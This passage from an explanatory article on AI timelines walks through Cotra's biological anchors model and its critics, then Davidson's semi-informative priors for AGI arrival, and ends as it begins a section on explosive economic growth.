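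Cotra gave the medium-horizon hypothesis the most weight because she expected the various shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months to hours or days, but not to seconds. She acknowledged that these weights were judgments. She put an 80% probability on the computation implied by the long-horizon hypothesis, or less, being enough, but could see how someone else might put it at a third.

The last 10% is Cotra's probability that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. In her timeline calculation, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see a case for 50%. AlphaStar's training used less computation than she estimated animal nervous systems performed in a single second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more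 capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, but the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out in the central forecast, as Scott Alexander observed in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The medium-horizon hypothesis alone produces almost the same median date as all the hypotheses combined. Showing that the nematode estimate is absurd therefore wouldn't refute the median forecast, which depends much more on the assumption that a model of roughly brain size is the right thing to train.

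### Whether the brain is evidence about AI at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, rejected that assumption in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. As an analogy, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts.

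When he did discuss a biological estimate, it was extremely loose. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought training AI was comparable to something between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from experience. On Cotra's figures, that range is 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he summarised his reply to Cotra: neither of them knew the answer, and her premises were "clearly false". He added that if he had to say in which direction she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

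Cotra had already given a partial answer in her report. Her argument required only that engineers' designs differ from nature's by a fairly modest and predictable factor, not that brains and neural networks work alike. As evidence, she cited a short study in which Christiano compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy, and that manufacturing them took roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much. Cotra also checked her framework against the models of 2020. If it was right, they should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. The check is weak because there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a mouse.

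Christiano's ranges are wide enough to change the estimate greatly. Cotra made her model ten times larger than a brain, which is the low end of the range for energy. At the high end, the model would be 100 times larger again, with 100 times as many parameters, and so would need about 40 times as many training examples. Training would then take roughly 4,000 times more computation. The estimate in the one-second example above would rise from about 10³¹ to nearly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon hypothesis. Even if the gap between nature and engineering is steady for any one measure, forecasters still have to know which measure applies to AI.

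Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the method a lukewarm defense in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2025 post, calling it the worst way to predict timelines apart from all the others that people had tried. His main reply was that the same reasoning had more or less worked when researchers applied it to a few technologies where the answer was known. But Shah agreed that a constant gap across such different technologies would be surprising, and he described the support for it, an eight-page document, as "very small and fragile". He wanted researchers to define which measures the claim covers, compare more technologies, and check whether the gap was equally steady in 1950 or 2000. He also asked why one should compare the sizes of a brain and a network rather than the computation that trained each. Comparing training computation leads to something like Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, which has a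 far lower median than any of her three network hypotheses.

Shah suggested a theory that might explain a constant gap. Evolution and human engineering both search for good designs, and both are far from finding the best ones. How well each performs might then depend mostly on how much searching it has done, whatever it is designing. Nobody had worked out this theory in detail, and Shah thought Open Philanthropy's researchers had better uses for their time.

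Another commenter doubted that such a speculative argument, even the best available, should change anyone's forecast much, since people can produce speculative arguments for any date. Shah answered that he gave the framework a medium probability of being a generally good way to think about the subject. He had started with hardly any basis for a forecast, so even a rough argument with some connection to reality could reasonably change his forecast a lot.

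Karnofsky relied more on the range of the hypotheses than on any one of them. On Cotra's projections, developers would begin the century unable to run a model the size of a brain and end it able to afford the computation required by even some of her highest estimates. If that is right, there would still be reason to expect transformative AI this century even if estimates of the brain's efficiency were wrong by a few orders of magnitude, though the expected date would change. In a comment on the 2025 post, Karnofsky also argued that people can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts if they choose actions that work across many scenarios.

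Reading the estimates as a rough upper bound answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. Epoch AI's guide describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on the date of arrival. A method that needs less computation and isn't based on the brain would make transformative AI arrive sooner, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra's forecast was too late. The bound fails only if brute force does not work even at these scales, a possibility Cotra covered mainly with the last 10% of her probability.

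## Turning a computation estimate into a date

Cotra's median for the medium-horizon hypothesis is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of that size would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, more than 3,000 times the world's annual output. The second half of her model estimates when somebody could pay for such a run by projecting three trends: the price of computation, spending on the largest training run, and algorithmic progress.

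### The price of computation

Cotra projected that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. That was slightly faster than the trend from 2010 to 2018 but slightly slower than Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. She set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, ten million times the 2020 figure. At a steady 2.5 years per doubling, FLOP per dollar would reach that ceiling in the late 2070s.

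According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the recent, slower trend seemed more informative to Cotra because it probably reflected diminishing returns. But the older, faster trend had continued for a long time through several changes of hardware, so she did not want to extend the slower one through the whole century. She expected a one-off gain within 5 to 10 years from chips designed for deep learning. For later decades, she allowed for new technologies such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits.

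Cotra trusted this forecast for the years up to about 2040, but much less for later years. She thought it more likely than her other estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because the chip industry produces detailed forecasts and she had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts.

A reader replying to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost about $3 trillion in 2050 and as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080. The trend in factory costs therefore has to end, and computation may then stop getting cheaper. This is a bigger problem for Cotra's forecasts for late in the century than for her forecasts for the 2030s.

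### What a developer would spend

Cotra guessed that in 2020 the most expensive training run for an unreleased model had cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected the figure to reach $1 billion by 2025, or $300 million on a more conservative forecast. She was forecasting when a developer would finish a run, which may be well before anyone outside the company hears of it.

For the years after 2025, she worked backwards from how much a company would pay for a whole project to build a transformative model, and what share of that would go on computation for the final training run. She projected that spending on a training run would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until one run cost 1% of the annual output of the largest national economy (about $200 billion in 2020), after which spending would grow with that economy at 3% a year. Hadshar reports that the forecasting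 model itself uses a doubling time of 2.5 years.

This part of the forecast depends on what developers believe as well as what they can afford. A company will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one training run only if it expects the result to be worth that much and investors or a government agree.

### Algorithmic progress

For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six programs that had been the best at classifying images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at various times between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation it took to train each one to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The 2019 program needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet had. Over the whole period, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved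 about every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown reported a similar rate for commercial software that solves optimisation problems. On fixed hardware, the time it needed to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), the only other systematic study Cotra knew of, found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Cotra did not examine it closely, because it mostly predated deep learning, but Christiano told her that its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

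Cotra then assumed slower rates for a transformative model. Researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as ImageNet, but nobody had a transformative model to practise on, so improvements would have to come indirectly, through methods developed for other tasks. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She chose halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, and capped the total reduction by 2100 at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold.

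The adjustment makes a large difference. Over ten years, halving every 16 months cuts the requirement about 180-fold, while halving every two years cuts it 32-fold and every three years only tenfold. Cotra left the size of the adjustment to judgment and expected many readers to change it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as saying, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main components. Algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed, and this later proved to be her most consequential error.

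Cotra wrote in 2022 that all three trends were simple extrapolations she had not thought much about. They continue at a set pace regardless of how much money goes into research or whether AI systems begin to do some of it. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shah said that leaving out the effect of AI systems doing research was the main reason Cotra's dates were too late.

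### From three trends to a probability

The model combines these trends with the six hypotheses about training. In any year *t*, the probability that somebody can afford to train a transformative model is:

P(t) = sum over the six hypotheses of wᵢ × Fᵢ(D(t) × B(t) × Aᵢ(t))

- wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis *i*, such as 30% for the medium horizon.
- D(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys.
- B(t) is the budget of the largest training run, in dollars.
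- Aᵢ(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the requirement since 2020.
- Fᵢ(x) is the probability, under hypothesis *i*, that x FLOP would have been enough with 2020 algorithms.

The product D × B × A is effective compute, measured in 2020 terms. Cotra held back 10% of her probability, so the weights add up to 90% and P can never exceed that.

The year 2030 makes a convenient example. After four doublings since 2020, a dollar buys 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Two doublings after 2025, the largest budget is $4 billion. Together they buy 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose, as a simplification, that the probability under each hypothesis forms a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The calculation is then:

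| Hypothesis | Halving time; largest reduction | Median FLOP needed in 2030 | Chance that 6.4 × 10²⁷ is enough | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years; 100-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 60% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Short horizon | 3 years; 100-fold | 10³⁰ | 19% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Genome | 3 years; 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³² | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Medium horizon | 2 years; 1,000-fold | 9 × 10³² | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
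| Long horizon | 2 years; 10,000-fold | 3 × 10³⁶ | under 0.1% | 15% | 0% |
| Evolution | 2 years; 100,000-fold | 3 × 10³⁹ | under 0.1% | 10% | 0% |

The total is just under 8%. Cotra's own distributions are less regular than bell curves, but her model also gives about 8% for 2030, according to Hadshar. Nearly all of that probability comes from the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which together have only a quarter of the weight. A forecaster who found those two more plausible than Cotra did would therefore give a much higher probability for the next decade.

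By 2050, a dollar buys 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the budget has reached its ceiling of 1% of the largest economy, about $500 billion, which is enough for 2 × 10³² FLOP. The medium-horizon median has fallen by the full factor of 1,000, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so training is more likely than not to be affordable under that hypothesis, which has the most weight. Across all the hypotheses, the model's total probability is 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100.

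### Why sources give 2050, 2052 or 2053

The probability is 46% in 2050 and is rising by about two percentage points a year, so it reaches 50% in about 2052. Astral Codex Ten reported that year, and Cotra rounded it to 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares her model with a later one by Davidson, gives 2053 without explaining the extra year. It may be a different rounding of the same curve. The differences between these figures don't reflect a change of mind by Cotra.

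All of these dates are for when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. The model itself would arrive later, because a developer would still have to gather the data and train it. Cotra did not try to model events that might stop AI research. She still treated the results as close to her overall view, because other ways of thinking about timelines had given her little reason to depart from them.

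### Whether the model restates Moore's law

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, argued that the whole model rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a method that needs an enormous amount of it, such as repeating evolution, will eventually become affordable. Nostalgebraist tested this by changing how much computers would improve. With no improvement, the probability by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%. With an 864-fold improvement (144-fold from conventional advances, multiplied by sixfold from something new), it was 52%.

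In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu cited these figures as evidence that the model produced nonsense. He thought the 34% was the result of the 144-fold improvement, so a further sixfold improvement seemed to add 18 points. Christiano, who disclosed that Cotra was his wife, pointed out the mistake, and Luu corrected his post. The 18 points came from the whole 864-fold improvement, which is about three orders of magnitude. Cotra's full forecast adds about four more orders of magnitude and another 26 points. Each order of magnitude therefore adds roughly six points, as expected when the probability is spread over about 20 of them.

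Christiano agreed that hardware made a significant difference, but thought it small compared with the uncertainty about training, since the range being tested was ten-millionfold. Physics limits how cheap computation can become, and ordinary technological trends suggest a minimum amount of progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* adds that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date from it.

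The strength of Nostalgebraist's objection depends on which of Cotra's figures it is applied to. The median of 2052 requires computation to become about 7,000 times cheaper than in 2020, far more than the 144-fold gain from conventional advances. If the gain stopped at 864-fold, the median would be close to 2100. But the 15% probability by 2036 requires only about an 84-fold gain, which conventional advances would provide. Karnofsky's 2016 case for making AI a priority depended on the probability by 2036, so doubts about the distant future of computer chips hardly affect it.

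Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

### Fixed values and other people's inputs

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident. It gives a wide range for the computation required but a single value for inputs such as the time computing prices take to halve. Hobbhahn wanted probability distributions for these inputs too, and he expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He thought transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040, even after allowing for wars, pandemics and economic disruption.

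In the 2030 example, the total rises from 8% to about 12% if the requirement halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet, and Cotra's caps stay in place. The caps limit the increase, because at that rate the short-horizon hypothesis would reach its maximum hundredfold reduction by 2029. A forecaster unsure about both the rate and the caps would have to allow for considerably higher probabilities. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and published a spreadsheet so that readers could change them. But readers who change one number at a time will not see how likely it is that several are wrong in the same direction.

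*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* expresses doubt that the report should make anyone much less uncertain about timelines, because its distribution for the computation requirement covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. Hadshar and the institute then used the superforecasters' median answers as inputs to Cotra's model, but kept her estimates of the computation required.

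| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
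| Median | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, partly because their question was only about ImageNet, but the model's median date with their inputs was still 40 years later than hers. Their forecast of slower growth in spending explained more of the gap than any other input, yet by 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than they expected for 2024. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of them probably rejected the model's premises as well as Cotra's inputs.

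### Whether a better method would arrive first

In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that 2050 was too late for a median, for reasons that did not depend on any of these inputs. He expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI whose effects nobody could forecast by extrapolating from the progress of existing algorithms. He thought new approaches could in principle delay AI but would, on balance, speed it up. Transformative AI would arrive well before 2050 if deep learning could produce it soon. If deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would have 30 years to find a better approach, and they would probably succeed.

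Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress leave little room for such a discovery. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, algorithmic progress over the whole century can reduce the computation requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. A new method that reduced it by a factor of a million in 2035 would fall outside the forecast.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's essay attacked assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers would build transformative AI and how directly the report's estimates translate into timelines. He did not think the report should change the minds of people who expected AI soon for other reasons. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines.

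This defends the method well, but the median less well. If 2052 is the date by which brute force has an even chance of being affordable, and better methods might come first, then the median for transformative AI should be earlier than 2052. Cotra instead used roughly 2052 as her overall median. Caveats did not satisfy Yudkowsky. He wrote in the essay that a long report full of alternative calculations would lead readers to give the estimate more authority, and that an author this uncertain should have discarded the approach and started over.

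### A median of 2030 from the same spreadsheet

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reached a very different date using Cotra's model. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he thought most accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Elsewhere he wrote that he could get roughly the same year by changing only the distribution of computation required, which he considered the most subjective and most important input.

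In comments on Cotra's draft, he nonetheless called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared its framework to the models that climate scientists use. He thought it assumed very little. Someone who expected a shortage of data to hold AI back, for example, could raise the computation requirement and make it fall more slowly. He wanted everyone to base their timelines on some version of the model.

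Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion. If the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, he asked, why not admit that forecasters start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it? Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, rather than the reverse. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition was still central to his own forecasts.

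The re-run shows that the model's structure does not favour 2050 over 2030. The model converts a forecaster's beliefs about computation into a date, so the date is only as reliable as those beliefs. It can still show where two forecasters disagree. On Cotra's figures for prices, budgets and algorithms, the largest project in 2030 could afford a training run equivalent to roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than 100,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. A forecaster whose median is 2030 gives about a 50% chance that this is enough, while Cotra gave about 8%. They disagree about how large a model has to be and how long its training tasks must last, which better forecasts of chip prices or budgets would not settle.

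## Estimating the chance of AGI from the history of research alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to avoid the questions about model size and training that divide users of Cotra's method. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field, and who has since learned only three things each year: how many researchers work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020.

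He chose 2036 to make his answer easy to compare with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate for transformative AI. His definition of AGI also requires the AI to do each task for no more than a human would cost.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

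Each year of AGI research is a trial that can succeed or fail, and all 64 trials from 1956 to 2020 failed. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%.

Laplace's rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew this in 1956. The rule doesn't account for that knowledge, so under it the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the record of failure. Its estimate for 2036 is therefore too high.

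The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

### The first-trial probability

Davidson's solution was to replace Laplace's 50% with a much lower starting figure, the "first-trial probability". This is the chance of success that a reasonable person would have given to the first year of research. If it is *p*, and *b* = 1/*p* − 1, then after *n* failed years the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

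m / (b + n + m)

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of failure. After *n* failures, the next year fails with probability (b + n)/(b + n + 1), the year after that with probability (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. Most terms cancel, leaving (b + n)/(b + n + m) as the chance that all *m* years fail. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success.

His central value for *p* was 1/300, which makes *b* 299. With 64 years of failure and 16 years to come, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, as in his report. Laplace's rule is the special case where *p* is 1/2 and *b* is 1, and it gives 16/81, or 20%. In the report, *p* instead stands for the unknown true chance of success in each trial, and the first-trial probability is the average of the values *p* might have.

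The number *b* is the period, in years, within which success is initially as likely as not, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies an even chance of AGI within 299 years of 1956. Choosing *p* by considering a long period also removes the problem of units, because someone who thinks AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century can divide that century into years or months and get almost the same forecast.

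A low starting probability makes past failure much less informative. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/66. If the chance starts at 1/300, they reduce it only to 1/364, because anyone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised by 64 years without it. Davidson therefore rejected the argument that decades of failure mean AGI must be very unlikely soon. In his framework, past failure mostly counts against very high estimates, and a probability well below 5% by 2036 comes mainly from having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

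The formula assumes one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does. Assuming half a success instead gives each failure more weight, but it lowers the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6% when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

### Choosing comparisons for AGI

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with four reference classes, or groups of cases that resemble it in some way.

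| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | Relevance to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious view and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | There are about ten, and it would be surprising if even one arrived within a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
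| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two, and AGI cannot be more likely than transformative technologies in general | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians resolve about one open conjecture in 170 each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher", without using a formula to combine these figures. The best data were for mathematical conjectures, which he thought were the least like AGI. The most relevant class, ambitious technologies, left out fields that had tried and failed. He tried to correct for this with his cautious central value, which implies a 25% chance of success in a century.

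Davidson called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought that a reasonable person's numbers might differ from his by a factor of three or more. Such differences change the forecast considerably. With years as trials and a start in 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, 1/100 gives 8.9%, 1/1000 gives 1.5% and 1/3000 gives 0.5%. The formula is uncontroversial given its assumptions, but the result depends mostly on the choice of comparisons.

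Reviewers suggested other comparisons, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Someone who grouped AGI with the ancient ambitions would start with a far lower probability. Davidson did not know what figures these comparisons would give if worked out.

A reader of Tom Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. If the method made too many of them likely within a few years, there would be reason to distrust it. Davidson attempted this check using the class of technologies under development in 2020. The result suggested that first-trial probabilities above 1/100 might be too high, but he put little weight on the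 exact limit.

### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. In a second version, a trial is therefore a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. Davidson used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort that AGI would require, and because research tends to have diminishing returns.

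If AI research had grown as fast as American research in general, about 4.3% a year, this version would give the same answer as counting years. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over the previous two decades. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year of typical growth. The 64 past years count as 160 trials and the next 16 as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The probability rises by less than two and a half times because faster growth also means more past failures.

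In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He assumed that one doubling of total research was equivalent to about five doublings of computation, based on the same study of image classifiers that Cotra used to estimate algorithmic progress. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

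He then averaged this approach with three others that used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by evolution, or both. This raised the central estimate for the computation version to 15%. He acknowledged that these comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of his report. They also make his forecast partly dependent on Cotra's, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

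The start date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and each year counted as a trial, starting in 2000 raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. That was when computing power comparable to a brain's first became available for $1 billion. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the estimate to 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate was about 3%. A late start has a larger effect when the first-trial probability is high, because it removes many failures that would otherwise lower the estimate.

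### The results for 2036 and 2100

For his final estimates, Davidson gave each version an initial weight and reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights because AGI had not been developed by 2020. For example, if two versions started with equal weight, and one implied a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 while the other implied 25%, the first would end up with twice the weight of the second.

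| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Initial weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
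| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He set the weights by intuition. He considered the low and high estimates fairly extreme, because the low one combines several cautious assumptions and the high one several aggressive ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the central forecast at about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. The guide mistakenly gives 4% as his first-trial probability, but 4% is the approximate chance of AGI by 2036 when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

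The central curve rises slowly after 2036 partly because he assumed that, from then on, the number of researchers would grow 4% a year instead of 11% and spending on the largest training run would stay at $1 billion. The curve doesn't reach 50% by 2100, so the forecast, unlike Cotra's, has no median date this century.

### Leaving out the evidence about AI

The framework excludes evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, what AI researchers expect and how much of the work towards AGI remains. Davidson acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence, but said that excluding it was the purpose of the exercise. Someone who starts at 5% can ask whether the specific evidence about AI justifies a higher or lower probability, and the more they trust that evidence, the less they should rely on his estimate.

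He noted that the AI systems of 2020 were far from AGI, which was a reason to lower the probability for the next few years, but that surveys of experts and Cotra's report supported higher probabilities over the following decades. His central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6% for a reader who was confident that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025.

For the same growth in research and computation, that adjustment would lower the estimate by the same amount whether AI had stagnated or improved enormously during those five years, because the method does not account for AI's actual progress. The method is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about AI, but it becomes less useful as direct evidence accumulates.

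### What reviewers said about the mathematics

Davidson published three academic reviews of the report with his replies. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning about uncertainty, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. He thought the result was probably as reasonable as any other if the goal was a single number, though he wouldn't bet money on it.

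Halpern's main objection was to using a single probability at all. Someone may give a 50% chance of heads to both a coin they know is fair and a coin they know nothing about, but be much more confident in the first estimate. Averaging many forecasts into one figure hides this difference. Halpern preferred to keep a set of weighted probabilities and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret after applying the weights. Regret here means the loss from not having chosen the best action.

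In reply, Davidson gave an example in which this would change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally plausible forecasts, AGI is near in one and far away in four. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, so a funder that maximises the average would not invest. But a funder that minimises its worst regret would invest, because investing when AGI is far away loses only 1, while failing to invest when it is near loses 2. Davidson agreed that the choice of decision rule deserved more study, but said that comparing rules would have required a much more ambitious report covering specific actions and their value.

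Philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed a draft and objected that its estimate of 7.3% was too precise. The published report rounds its central estimate to 8%, with a warning that only the first significant figure is meaningful. Economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout.

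Another question was whether research resembles a series of independent trials. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* doubted that a "first trial" had any clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Halpern noted that if AGI required three breakthroughs in sequence, the chance of success would change after each one. Hostile governments or a war over AI could change it too.

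Davidson agreed that assuming a constant chance was unrealistic, since it makes the first year of research the most likely year for AGI to arrive. He tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, and kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because the model moves probability from the earliest years to later ones.

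This result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements remain. If three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years, the chance of completing them all by 2036 would be only 0.8%, even with Laplace's optimistic 50% first-trial probability for each. But counting the missing achievements would have required judging the state of AI, which he had excluded. He argued that other reasonable models with similar inputs would change his estimate by less than a factor of two, but said this argument was not conclusive.

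## Whether AI could make the world economy grow explosively

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, so her forecast of an almost 80% chance of it by 2100 was also a forecast about economic growth. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson (2021) reasoned in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that if this record were strong evidence that world output would keep growing at about 3% a year until 2100, it would rule out transformative AI in Cotra's sense this century. Open Philanthropy would then have had less reason to favour AI over its other causes.

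### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman had already studied a much longer record, in which growth was far from steady. He estimated world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or $400 a year for each of 4 million people. By 2019 it was about $74 trillion, double the level in 2000, whereas the first doublings probably took thousands of years. The ancient figures are rough and rely mainly on population estimates, since most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800.

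A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. World output has grown faster than that, because its growth rate has tended to rise with its size. The simplest equation for this pattern is:

growth rate = c × Y^B

In this model, world output Y grows at a rate of cY^B, where c and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his post, estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If output is now growing at a rate g, it reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years.

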